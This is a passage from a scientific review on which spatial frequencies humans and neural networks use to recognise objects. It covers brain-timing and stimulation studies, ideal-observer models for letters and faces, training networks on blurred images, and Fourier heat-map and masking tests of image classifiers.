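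In the first experiment, nine people tried to recognise line drawings of objects. Each drawing appeared for 63 milliseconds between two masks, which made it hard to see, and was repeated up to five times. The researchers compared brain activity in trials where someone recognised an object with activity in trials where the same person failed to recognise the same object. In the left orbitofrontal cortex, the difference peaked 130 milliseconds after the drawing appeared. In the fusiform gyrus, a region of the temporal cortex, it peaked at 180 milliseconds on the right side and 215 on the left. The frontal peak thus came about 50 milliseconds before the earlier fusiform peak, as the model requires.

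Some of the early frontal activity might reflect memory instead of recognition. People tended to fail with a drawing at first and succeed later, so the trials with recognition would mostly have come after more exposures to the drawing. The frontal activity was also weaker when the drawing appeared for 198 milliseconds without masks and was easy to recognise. Bar's group think that a first guess helps less when recognition is easy, and add that objects in daily life are seldom as clear as an isolated drawing on a screen.

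In the second experiment, people saw photographs of objects for 750 milliseconds, either unfiltered or with mainly low or mainly high spatial frequencies, and said whether each showed a real object or an abstract sculpture. The orbitofrontal cortex responded similarly to low-frequency and unfiltered pictures but differently to high-frequency ones, with the largest difference at about 115 milliseconds. The researchers also measured coupling, which is how closely the rhythms of two brain regions were synchronized. According to *Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience*, coupling between the early visual areas and the orbitofrontal cortex peaked at about 85 milliseconds, and coupling between the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral stream peaked at about 135 milliseconds. High-frequency pictures produced no significant coupling between either pair of regions.

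*Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience* also describes the study as showing that low-frequency images produce frontal activity before temporal activity, but this merges two experiments. The 50-millisecond lead comes from unfiltered line drawings, while the contrast between low and high frequencies comes from the photographs. Together they make a reasonable case, but the timing of the frontal lead for low-frequency pictures is an inference. High-frequency pictures did produce some orbitofrontal response, but not the coupling.

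People did better with the high-frequency photographs, classifying 90 per cent correctly in an average of 668 milliseconds, compared with 71 per cent and 723 milliseconds for the low-frequency ones. (To compare brain activity at equal speeds, the researchers left out trials until both averages were 700 milliseconds.) Unfiltered photographs took 607 milliseconds, which Bar's group took to mean that the best performance needs both kinds of information. That interpretation fits the model, but removing the low frequencies impaired performance less than removing the high ones.

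Another group has confirmed that the orbitofrontal cortex takes part in early perception, though with different timing. *Reentrant Processing in Intuitive Perception* reports scalp recordings from people who looked at coherent and incoherent pictures. Activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex began to differ between the two kinds of picture at about 200 milliseconds, 70 milliseconds later than the frontal peak in Bar's first experiment and slightly later than the first temporal peak. The pictures and the task were different, so this doesn't refute Bar's result, but the 50-millisecond frontal lead needs to be supported by data from more than nine people.

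### Stimulating the frontal lobe

Recordings can't show that the frontal activity helps people recognise objects. In *Transcranial Stimulation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex Affects Decisions about Magnocellular Optimized Stimuli*, Bognár, Csete and colleagues (2017) tried to change that activity in 48 students by passing a weak electric current (1 milliampere for 20 minutes) between electrodes on the forehead and crown. A third of the students received anodal current, which tends to make the cells under the forehead electrode more excitable. Another third received cathodal current, which tends to have the opposite effect, and the rest received a sham treatment with almost no current. Before and after the treatment, each student saw 100 filtered pictures of objects and judged whether each object was larger or smaller than a shoebox in real life.

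| Current | Low-frequency pictures, before and after | High-frequency pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Anodal | 91.3% and 97.0% correct | 91.1% and 91.2% correct |
| Cathodal | 92.3% and 89.9% | 89.8% and 90.2% |
| Sham | 91.0% and 91.8% | 89.3% and 87.7% |

Accuracy changed significantly only for low-frequency pictures, and in opposite directions for the two currents. A general effect on decision-making should have changed accuracy for both kinds of picture. Bognár and colleagues conclude that magnocellular information passes through the orbitofrontal cortex.

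This is better evidence of cause than any recording, but the effects are small. Each student saw 50 low-frequency pictures per session, so students gave about three more correct answers with the anodal current and about one fewer with the cathodal current. Each group had only 16 students, and the experimenter knew which current each student received. The current also had no detectable effect on response times, although in Bar's model the main purpose of a first guess is to save time. Bognár and colleagues note that the electrode on the crown would have had the opposite effect on the motor cortex, which controls the button press, and this could have hidden a change in speed.

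### Pictures that people recognise faster from high frequencies

Awasthi, Sowman and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct spatial scale sensitivities for early categorization of faces and places*, showed 15 people pictures of faces and buildings for 33 milliseconds each and asked which of the two they had seen. Each picture contained only frequencies below 8 cycles per image or only frequencies above 25. People categorised faces slightly faster from low frequencies and buildings considerably faster from high ones. Magnetic brain recordings from another 15 people fit the result for faces, because a response that is typically strong for faces, about 170 milliseconds after the picture appears, came earlier for low-frequency faces than for high-frequency ones.

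The exposure was almost as short as the one at which the low-frequency scene dominated in Schyns and Oliva's hybrids. The results may differ because a city and a highway differ in their broad layout, whereas a building has many sharp, straight edges that a face lacks.

In *Early and late effects of objecthood and spatial frequency on event-related potentials* (2015), Craddock, Martinovic and Müller also found an advantage for high frequencies. Their 15 participants sorted pictures into natural objects, man-made objects and meaningless textures. They misclassified 8 per cent of the low-frequency pictures and 3 per cent of the high-frequency ones, and were slower with the low-frequency pictures. The response-time experiments gave conflicting results about which band people respond to faster.

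| Experiment | Task | Low-frequency pictures | High-frequency pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, faces | Face or place | 467 ms | 481 ms |
| Awasthi and colleagues, buildings | Face or place | 545 ms | 499 ms |
| Bar's group, 2006 | Real object or sculpture | 723 ms | 668 ms |
| Craddock and colleagues, 2015 | Natural, man-made or texture | 627 ms | 582 ms |
| Bognár and colleagues, before stimulation | Larger or smaller than a shoebox | 900 ms | 980 ms |

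Some of the disagreement may come from contrast. Craddock and colleagues equalised the contrast of their pictures after filtering, but Bognár and colleagues did so only before filtering, which may have left their low-frequency pictures with more contrast. Response times also include every step up to the button press, so they are a poor guide to which signal reached the brain first. Most of these pictures, like Harel and Bentin's, also lack the middle frequencies. The 2015 pictures left out most of the range from 9 to 47 cycles per image.

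Printed words are the clearest exception to coarse-to-fine processing. In Bertrand Pilon and Arguin's experiment, 16 people saw a word for 200 milliseconds and picked it out from four alternatives. The word contained one of four frequency bands, centred on 1.7, 3.5, 7.1 and 14.1 cycles per letter. Visual noise covered the word, and the balance between the two changed at random during the exposure, so the researchers could work out when a clear view helped. People made the best use of the highest band in the first 33 milliseconds, the second highest in the next 33, and the lowest from 67 to 150 milliseconds.

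This is almost the reverse of the order the hypothesis predicts. The pattern also depended on how fast the noise fluctuated, so a simple fine-to-coarse rule would not fully describe it either. Over the whole exposure, people did best with the two middle bands, which needed only about two thirds as much contrast as the outer ones for the same accuracy. Reading thus has quite a different time course from scene recognition, but the same preference for middle frequencies.

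### The two pathways

Bar's model depends on coarse information travelling along a fast pathway that bypasses the ventral stream. Bognár and colleagues cite recordings in which parvocellular signals arrive about 20 milliseconds after magnocellular ones, both at the relay station between the eye and the cortex and in V1. The separation is much less clear beyond V1. Nearly half of the magnocellular fibres feed into the ventral stream, so coarse information could reach the temporal cortex early without going through the frontal lobe. Michèle Fabre-Thorpe has proposed that magnocellular signals help to process the slower parvocellular ones through short feedback loops within the ventral stream. The stimulation experiment supports the frontal route, but Bognár and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out the ventral route.

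Filtering is also an unreliable way to separate the pathways, because a blurred picture of ordinary contrast probably stimulates both. The parvocellular pathway can't detect pictures of very low contrast, so experiments with such pictures are good evidence that people and monkeys can categorise objects from magnocellular signals. Bognár and colleagues took the faster responses to their low-frequency pictures as confirmation that their filters had worked. By that standard, the filters used in the 2006 and 2015 studies failed, because people responded faster to the high-frequency pictures.

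Craddock and colleagues complain that cutoffs are seldom based on physiology. They based their own on a brain-scanning study in which the orbitofrontal route responded most strongly to frequencies between 0.17 and 0.38 cycles per degree. In a picture 10 degrees wide, this is about 2 to 4 cycles per image, more than an octave below the bottom of the masking channel. If this range is right, the frequencies that prompt the first guess are far lower than the ones people rely on to recognize the object. The 2026 scans of people looking at noisy photographs can't show which frequencies the brain processes first, because functional magnetic resonance imaging is too slow.

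### Where "predominantly" comes from

Bernhard and colleagues state in their abstract that, according to cognitive science, human classification "relies predominantly on low spatial frequency components". In the body of the paper, they say more cautiously that low frequencies are important for efficient classification, and they cite three works in support.

Schyns and Oliva's 1994 study of scenes supports the claim that people favour the coarse scale in the first few hundredths of a second when two scenes compete. But Schyns and Oliva conclude in the abstract that recognition occurs at both coarse and fine scales, and the fine-scale (high-frequency) scene dominated at 150 milliseconds.

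The second is a 2010 paper by Martial Mermillod and colleagues, *Coarse scales are sufficient for efficient categorization of emotional facial expressions*. Its evidence comes from computer models that imitate nerve cells. Such a model can show that blurred faces contain enough information to tell a smile from a frown, but not that people rely on that information when they see a sharp face.

*The Importance of Starting Blurry* (French, Mermillod and colleagues, 2002) describes a computer simulation of how infants learn categories. To imitate young infants' poor vision, the simulation used a model retina built from Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of grating. Blur made members of the same category more alike and members of different categories less alike, which would make everyday categories such as "cat" and "dog" easier to learn. This suggests that blur could help early learning,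 but it doesn't show which spatial frequencies adults use.

Only the first of these works tested adults, and none of them measured which frequencies people depend on when the whole spectrum of an ordinary picture is available. Mermillod co-wrote the other two, as well as the paper by Bernhard and colleagues. The three works support the narrower claim that low frequencies can be enough for some broad categories and may have an advantage in the first moments of seeing a scene. A network that had to rely on low frequencies alone would be imitating how people see pictures shown for 30 milliseconds.

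## Models that explain which frequencies people use

People may favour middle frequencies because letters, faces and objects differ most from one another there, because human eyes are most sensitive there, or because of what people saw early in life. The first two explanations together predict the band for letters quite well, and how photographs of faces vary may explain part of the band for faces. Only the early-life explanation, which starts from the blurred vision of infants, predicts a reliance on low frequencies, and most tests with neural networks are evidence against it as an account of how people recognise objects.

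### Ideal observers and efficiency

A person may fail to recognise a filtered picture because the filter removed the necessary information, or because human vision can't use what remains. Kwon and Legge compared people with an ideal observer, a program that uses the available information optimally. This comparison can separate the two causes because the program fails only when the necessary information is missing.

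The program stores an exact copy, or template, of each picture that might appear. Suppose that it receives a noisy picture S, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at each pixel. If all the templates are equally likely, the probability that S came from template T is proportional to

exp( −Σ (S − T)² / 2σ² )

where the sum runs over all the pixels. The best choice is therefore the template with the smallest sum of squared differences from S. No person or machine can be right more often on average.

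Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, define efficiency as

efficiency = ideal observer's threshold energy / person's threshold energy

A person with an efficiency of 1 per cent needs 100 times the ideal observer's energy, or 10 times its contrast, to perform equally well. If efficiency is the same in every frequency band, any differences in performance between bands come from the pictures, whereas any change in efficiency from band to band must come from human vision.

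### Letters and faces in narrow bands

Gold and colleagues used ten capital letters and ten faces of people the participants knew well. They gave all the letters the same amplitude spectrum, did the same for the faces, and then filtered each image to keep only a band of spatial frequencies one or two octaves wide. Each letter or face appeared for about 0.4 seconds in flickering white noise, and the participant picked it out from ten unfiltered pictures.

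The ideal observer could identify letters and faces in every band. With one-octave bands, two people identified letters with about the same efficiency at every centre frequency from 2.2 to 35 cycles per letter height. One of them could identify faces only in the bands centred on 8.8 and 17.5 cycles per face height, and the other could do so in only one of those two bands.

Three people identified letters and faces filtered to two-octave bands of spatial frequency. For both, they were most efficient between about 3 and 12 cycles per object, where they did as well as with unfiltered pictures. In the highest band, from about 25 to 99 cycles, efficiency was roughly 2 to 3 times lower for letters and 3 to 16 times lower for faces. In the lowest band, below about 3 cycles, people could still identify letters but not faces.

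The highest efficiencies were only about 1 per cent, partly because the noise flickered and the ideal observer averages flickering noise over time much better than people do. With still noise, efficiency for letters rose to about 8 per cent.

People's difficulty with filtered faces must come from human vision, since the ideal observer did not show it. A fixed frequency channel is an obvious possible explanation, so Gold and colleagues simulated several. With a channel one octave wide, efficiency was higher for the best filtered faces than for unfiltered ones, which did not happen in people. With a channel three octaves wide, the simulation identified faces in most of the one-octave bands, where people failed. No combination of width, centre and internal noise reproduced all the results.

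A model that used only a small part of the image did better. It used the 2 per cent of pixels that were most informative in the band from 3 to 12 cycles, which for faces lay around the eyes, and its templates were randomly misaligned by about one pixel. Ignoring most of the image made low-frequency faces unrecognisable, and the misalignment impaired recognition at high frequencies, where a small shift puts light stripes on top of dark ones, so the model worked best at middle frequencies. However, it was two to five times as efficient with faces as with letters, whereas people were about equally efficient with both. Gold and colleagues offer the model as a partial account.

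### Predicting the letter band

People can identify letters in almost any band, but they prefer roughly 3 cycles per letter when the whole spectrum is available. Chung and colleagues explain such a preference without a special channel for letters. In their model, sensitivity to letters at a frequency of f cycles per degree is

C(f) · I(f · h)

where C is the contrast sensitivity function, I is the information about the letter's identity, and h is the letter's height in degrees. The product f · h converts the frequency to cycles per letter. To measure I, they ran an ideal observer on 26 lowercase letters, one band at a time. The information peaked at 2.07 cycles per letter and was spread over about four octaves.

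Take a letter 0.3 degrees high. Its information peaks at 2.07/0.3 = 6.9 cycles per degree, while the contrast sensitivity of the person they measured peaked at about 2.9. Between these frequencies, information rises at about the same rate as sensitivity falls (on logarithmic axes), so the product peaks about halfway between them, at

√(6.9 × 2.9) ≈ 4.5 cycles per degree

or 1.35 cycles per letter. For a letter twice as high, the information peaks at 3.45 cycles per degree and the product at about 3.2, which is 1.9 cycles per letter. The preferred frequency thus changes with letter size, as it does in people, even though the information in the letter stays at the same number of cycles per letter.

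Chung and colleagues compared these predictions with results from three people, who identified faint letters filtered to one-octave bands. When people looked straight at the letters, they used bands that were 2.36 octaves wide on average, compared with 2.25 in the model. The model also approximately reproduced the effect of letter size. Chung and colleagues call the band in the model's results a "phantom" channel because the model has no channels. The only discrepancy they left unexplained was that, when people looked straight at the letters, their preferred frequencies were about a third of an octave higher than the model's.

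This explanation works well for faint letters on a clear screen, but less well for letters in strong noise. In strong noise, contrast sensitivity should be almost irrelevant to which band is best, yet people still use a narrow band that changes with letter size. Oruc and Landy suggest that people have adapted to their own contrast sensitivity over many years, which would reconcile the two sets of results. On that view, the model describes how people form the habit of using certain bands, and they keep that habit in conditions where it no longer helps.

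### The band for faces

Keil, Lapedriza and colleagues (2008), in *Preferred Spatial Frequencies for Human Face Processing*, put the band people use for faces at 8 to 16 cycles per face. However, Gold and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that estimates ranged from 1 to more than 25 cycles per face, partly because few researchers had measured how much information each band contained.

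Keil had earlier applied efficient coding to faces. He adjusted the amplitude spectra of face photographs to even out the strength of different frequencies. The adjusted spectra peaked at about 10 cycles per face, but only after he had removed the hair and shoulders. The 2008 study tested whether faces are also easiest to tell apart near that frequency. The researchers shrank 1,736 photographs of 55 people in steps from 64 pixels across to 10, which removes the high frequencies. At each size, they calculated three measures of how well the photographs separated by person. The best known, Fisher's, compares the differences between people's average pictures with the differences among photographs of the same person.

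All three measures peaked at about 37 pixels across, or roughly 16 cycles per face width. Removing the low frequencies as well made little difference, so they contributed little to telling people apart.

Larger pictures scored worse even though adding detail can't reduce the information in a picture. Fine detail changes with expression and pose, so it makes photographs of the same person less alike. This variation was absent from Gold and colleagues' experiment, which used only one photograph of each face and gave the ideal observer an exact template for it. This may be why Gold and colleagues found useful information in every band, while Keil and colleagues found a peak.

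The position of the peak is less certain. In an earlier paper, *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition*, the same researchers used 20 people and slightly different processing, and the measures peaked at 22 pixels across, or about 8 to 10 cycles per face. In both studies, the number of pixels at the peak was slightly below the number of photographs (1,369 pixels and 1,736 photographs in 2008, and 484 pixels and between 520 and 640 photographs in the earlier study). Fisher's measure in its usual form becomes unreliable near that point, so the peak may partly reflect the size of the collection. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because mutual information, one of the other measures, is calculated differently and peaked at the same image size.

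### Blurred vision in infancy

Newborns have an acuity of about 20/600, which limits them to roughly 1 cycle per degree, compared with 30 for an adult with 20/20 vision. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018) proposes that this blur is useful because, without fine detail, the infant's brain has to combine information from large areas, and it keeps doing so when vision sharpens.

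The proposal grew out of observations of children born with cataracts, who often have lasting trouble judging the arrangement of features in a face. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning about faces. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest instead that surgery gave them fairly sharp vision too abruptly. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* notes that children who gain sight late start with better acuity than newborns and reach normal colour sensitivity within days. They have also missed months or years of sight, so their difficulties fit both explanations.

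Infants' blurry vision does not necessarily limit them to low frequencies when these are measured in cycles per face. A face 15 centimetres wide spans about 17 degrees at a distance of half a metre, so a limit of 1 cycle per degree would allow up to 17 cycles per face at full contrast. That range includes the whole band that Keil and colleagues say adults use. The hypothesis therefore predicts a low band only for smaller or more distant objects.

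Vogelsang and colleagues tested the idea by training a neural network to recognise faces. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), blurred pictures enlarged the network's receptive fields, the areas of a picture that its individual units respond to. The fields stayed large after the switch to sharp pictures. A network that saw blurred faces and then sharp ones did best across a range of blur levels. One that saw the same pictures in the opposite order did poorly, and one that saw only sharp faces did even worse. Pawan Sinha, the senior investigator, warned that such networks may differ from human vision in important ways.

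### Gradual sharpening and mixed training

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and added a network trained on a mix of blurred and sharp faces. At every level of blur tested, this network beat the one that started with blurred faces. Adding 250 rounds of blurred pictures before the mixed training made the network less accurate than mixed training alone. Large receptive fields didn't help either. When the researchers reused the networks' learned features to recognise new faces, the features from sharp-only training worked better, although their receptive fields were smaller.

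Early blur helped in the original comparison only because the test included blurred pictures. On sharp faces, the network trained only on sharp pictures did better. Katzhendler and Weinshall conclude that a network tested on both kinds of picture should be trained on both, preferably in random order.

Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, found that the effects of early training on blurred images last better for faces than for objects. They began with a blur that halves the amplitude at about 5 cycles per image and removed it in four steps. After training, a network trained on 395 celebrities could still recognise blurred faces and was still tuned to low frequencies. A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories became tuned to higher frequencies at each step and lost its ability to recognise blurred objects. The same happened when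 the task was to distinguish dog breeds or bird species, and even when it was only to tell living things from other objects. Jang and Tong conclude that blur in infancy is not enough to explain why adults can recognise blurred objects.

In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) directly compared gradual sharpening with mixed training. They trained one network on sharp ImageNet pictures and another on pictures that became sharper every 100 rounds. A third network went through the same stages but kept seeing some pictures from earlier ones. In its last stage, half the pictures were sharp and the rest had one of the four earlier levels of blur.

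The gradually trained network's accuracy on the most blurred pictures dropped to 0 per cent as soon as its training first moved to sharper ones. The mixed network could still recognise blurred pictures, but it lost nine percentage points of accuracy on sharp ones.

| Frequencies kept in the test pictures | Trained on sharp pictures only | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 cycles per image | 0% | 32% |
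| Below 18 | 21% | 48% |
| Below 30 | 36% | 50% |
| Below 48 | 48% | 51% |
| All | 60% | 51% |

The drop to zero is surprising because the sharper pictures still contained all the low frequencies. Avberšek and colleagues suggest that a network suppresses coarse information once finer information makes it redundant.

They also gave 28 people an easier version of the task, with ten categories and each picture shown for 150 milliseconds. On the most blurred pictures, people were almost three times as accurate as the network trained on sharp pictures, but the mixed network was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people. The participants had no practice with blurred pictures during the experiment, but they had seen blur all their lives, in objects nearer or further than the point of focus and in much of what they saw from the corner of the eye. This continuing experience is closer to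 mixed training than to a blurred infancy.

Training a network on a mix of blurred and sharp images makes it tolerate blur, but it still doesn't recognise objects the way people do. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) found in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* that a network trained on this mix matched people's accuracy on blurred objects, while training on gradually sharpened images brought little improvement. But people were much better than any of the networks at recognising images that contained only a band of high frequencies, centred on roughly 34 cycles per image. The network trained on the mix also relied far less on shape than people do.

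### Training that imitates more of development

Newer studies have imitated infant vision more closely. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and colleagues (2025) blurred every picture in the first stage of training and then reduced the blur in steps. Accuracy on blurred pictures again fell sharply once the network moved on to sharp ones. They fixed this by bringing back the earlier levels of blur, so that about a fifth of the pictures were blurred in the last and longest stage. The full method reduced errors on pictures with noise, fog and other damage by up to 8.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 per cent on a 100-category version of ImageNet. Because this method included blur throughout training, the gain isn't evidence that early blur alone has a lasting effect.

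In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained AI models on pictures that imitated the development of human vision from birth to age 25. The pictures became sharper and more colourful during training, and fainter patterns became visible. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the researchers removed frequency components weaker than a threshold, which they lowered with age.

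The pictures used to test the networks had the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. It is about 0.96 in adults.

| Aspects of development in the training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness only | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
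| Contrast sensitivity only | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast sensitivity had a far larger effect than blur, although each result comes from a single training run. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages of development, the shape bias was lower. This result is better evidence for a developmental sequence than the tests with blur alone.

High frequencies also convey shape, so a preference for shape is not evidence of a reliance on low frequencies. The contrast threshold probably removes much fine detail, since the weakest components of natural images are mostly fine, but it can spare the strong edges that a blur would soften. Lu and colleagues found that strong components mainly preserve an object's overall structure, while weak ones mainly carry texture. An infant's limited sensitivity to contrast could therefore lead the visual system to favour shape without leading it to favour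 low frequencies.

### Low and middle bands

The explanations make different predictions about the band that adults should prefer.

| Explanation | Predicted band | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Letter information and contrast sensitivity | Middle | Fits faint letters but not letters in strong noise |
| Attention to a few places, such as the eyes | Middle | Fits some results for faces and letters |
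| Differences between people's faces | Middle | Peaks at 8 to 16 cycles per face, depending on the photographs |
| Blurred vision in infancy | Low | Lasting effects in networks for faces but not for objects |
| Lifelong experience of blurred and sharp pictures | None in particular | Fits people's tolerance of blur |

None of these studies predicted the band of about 11 to 32 cycles per image that people use to recognize everyday objects in photographs. An ideal observer is hard to build for this task because it would need templates for every way a dog can look in a photograph, whereas 26 letters in one font need only 26 templates. Researchers could instead apply Keil and colleagues' measures to photographs of objects, one octave at a time, and multiply the result by the contrast sensitivity function. If the product peaked near 19 cycles per image, childhood would not be needed to explain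 the preference. If it peaked much lower, people would be neglecting useful low frequencies, and a network that used them could have an advantage over human vision.

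## Tests of which frequencies neural networks use

Noise impairs neural networks over a range of spatial frequencies two to six times as wide, in octaves, as the range over which it impairs people. Networks can also learn to recognise objects from fine detail so faint that people hardly notice it. However, networks learn from low frequencies first, and what they learn there carries over much better to ordinary pictures, so these results don't show that networks rely mainly on high frequencies. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, still differed from people in 2026, and it is unclear whether the gap is closing.

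### What the probes measure

Researchers test networks by filtering pictures, adding noise to one frequency band, or adding one grating at a time.

If a researcher filters only the test pictures, a network may score low because the remaining frequencies don't contain enough information, or because it wasn't trained on filtered pictures. If the researcher filters the training pictures in the same way, the score shows how much usable information those frequencies contain, but not whether a network trained on ordinary pictures uses it.

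Adding noise to one frequency band is the same masking method used in the experiments on people. A Fourier heat map is a finer version that records how many errors a network makes when one grating at a time is added to the images. Both methods measure how easily a disturbance at a given frequency changes the network's answer. They don't quite measure which frequencies the network uses, because a strong grating could change the answer even at a frequency that contributes nothing to it on clean images.

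### High-frequency shortcuts

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suspected that networks do well on test pictures partly because these share superficial statistics with the training pictures. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters all over a picture.) They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel pictures. One kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles per image. The other removed the same randomly chosen tenth of the Fourier components from every picture. They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them.

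| Training pictures | Errors on ordinary pictures | Errors on low-pass pictures | Errors with random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random deletions | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary pictures made more than four times as many errors on pictures with the high frequencies removed. Jo and Bengio judged the objects in these still easy to recognise, but they didn't test people. Depth made little difference, as a 92-layer network did only slightly worse than the 200-layer one. Errors rose similarly on street photographs of house numbers, from 1.9 to 8.3 per cent.

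The second row shows that the low-pass pictures contain enough information for 93 per cent accuracy, so the network trained on ordinary pictures must have failed because it had not been trained on low-pass ones. This agrees with the experiments in which mixed training made networks tolerate blur. The random deletions doubled the error rate even though they spared most of every frequency band, so the network was sensitive to unfamiliar Fourier statistics in general, not only to the loss of high frequencies.

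Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the stronger claim that networks use high frequencies that people can't perceive. They split CIFAR-10 pictures at 12 cycles per image and showed eight that a network classified correctly from the high frequencies alone but wrongly from the low ones. To a person, the low-frequency versions look almost the same as the originals, while the high-frequency versions are barely visible. The researchers selected these eight pictures, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

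The same paper contains evidence that low frequencies matter more. Networks trained only on low-pass pictures, with cutoffs from 4 to 16 cycles per image, classified 62 to 77 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Networks trained only on high-pass pictures classified 9 to 20 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network trained on ordinary pictures also learned low frequencies first. After one pass through the training data, it could correctly classify about 40 per cent of the training pictures from frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise them, it learned almost nothing from those frequencies.

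Wang and colleagues also argue that using high frequencies forces a network to trade robustness for accuracy. If a person gives a picture and its low-pass version the same label but a network gives them different ones, the network must be wrong about one of them. If it is right about the original, an attacker can fool it by removing the high frequencies, provided that the perturbation budget allows so large a change. The argument is valid, but it hardly applies to ordinary adversarial perturbations, because their budgets are usually too small. In a picture 32 pixels wide with a 1/f² spectrum, the frequencies above 12 cycles per picture have roughly a tenth of the energy, and so about a third of the contrast. If the picture's brightness has a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range, removing them changes a typical pixel by about 20 of the 255 brightness levels, whereas the attacks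 of Bernhard and colleagues changed no pixel by more than 8.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered the training and test pictures in the same way, and therefore found much more usable information at high frequencies. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, one network was more than 50 per cent accurate on high-pass pictures that looked almost blank. Another was more than 30 per cent accurate on low-pass pictures that looked like blobs of colour. Networks can therefore learn to use either high or low frequencies.

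The high-pass pictures looked blank largely because their contrast was very low, and the researchers had to amplify it to print them. People can recognise many high-pass photographs when the contrast is high enough. In the experiment by Yoshihara and colleagues, people recognised them much better than networks trained on unfiltered or blurred pictures did. Networks thus outperform people at high frequencies mainly because they can use very faint detail, and they need suitable training to do so.

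### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues also introduced the Fourier heat map. For each pair of frequencies (i, j), they added a single grating to every test picture:

X′ = X + r · v · U(i, j)

Here X is the picture, U(i, j) is a grating scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The colour of each point on the map shows the network's error rate on pictures altered with one grating. The coarsest gratings are at the centre of the map, with finer ones further out.

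These gratings are much stronger than adversarial perturbations. For ImageNet, v was 15.7, which makes the brightness of a picture 224 pixels wide rise and fall by about 25 levels on the 255-level scale. Some gratings raised the error rate above 90 per cent, although people could still see what was in the pictures. The published ImageNet maps cover only frequencies up to 31 cycles per image in each direction, less than a third of the available range. Readers might take the outer edge of these maps for high frequencies, but it is close to the top of the 11 to 32 cycle band that people use.

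Networks with ordinary training were highly sensitive to every grating except the coarsest. Yin and colleagues then tested networks made more robust by either adding random noise to the training pictures or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, both methods greatly reduced errors from fine gratings but increased errors from the coarsest. With noise no finer than one cycle per image in each direction, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

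The same trade-off appeared with more realistic damage to pictures. Both kinds of training made networks more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, which mostly affect high frequencies, but less robust to fog and reduced contrast, which mostly affect low ones. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86 to 55 per cent. Putting a low-pass filter in front of a network had similarly mixed effects. AutoAugment, which trains networks on pictures altered in varied ways, improved robustness to nearly every kind of damage, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

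Heat maps don't always predict how well a network handles real pictures, however. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average power at each frequency as fog and added it to the training pictures. The resulting network's heat map improved at low frequencies, as expected, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. The noise didn't have the same structure as fog, and the network had learned to tolerate only the noise.

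*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies the method to networks with most of their connections removed to save computation, and reports separate averages for low and high frequencies. Researchers choose the boundary between the two. On CIFAR-10, the paper counts a grating as low-frequency if its horizontal and vertical frequencies add up to 8 or less, which covers half of the available range for upright stripes.

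### The channels of 76 networks

Subramanian and colleagues gave networks the same masking test that people took. They started with 88 networks, but 12 classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly even without noise, so they could measure the channels of only the other 76.

According to Subramanian and colleagues, the networks' channels were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, compared with 1.00 for people. The abstract describes this as "2-4 times wider", which understates the top of the range, since 5.98 octaves is about six times the human width. The networks' channels extended both above and below the human one. Their centres were similar to the human centre, which this analysis put at 39.6 cycles per image. (The later analysis of the same human data moved the centre to about 19, so comparing positions properly would require reanalysing the networks too.)

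The human width of 1.00 octave comes from fitting a single curve to the average of 14 people. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because each network also has its own curve. The narrowest network curve is about 1.6 times as wide as this average, and the widest is about 4.2 times as wide.

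The measurements are too coarse to rank similar networks. Each threshold could take only five values, so networks with quite different designs, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, got identical curves. The paper and its supplement also give conflicting results for individual networks. ViT-B, a vision transformer, has the narrowest curve in the paper but a much wider one in the supplement, where Noisy Student, a convolutional network, has the narrowest. The supplement also lists the network with the widest curve in the paper as too inaccurate to test.

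With that caution, the supplement's curves allow a rough comparison of designs. Each curve's width at half height is 2.35 times its standard deviation.

| Network | Type | Channel width |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 | Very large convolutional | 2.3 octaves |
| ViT-L | Large transformer | 3.0 |
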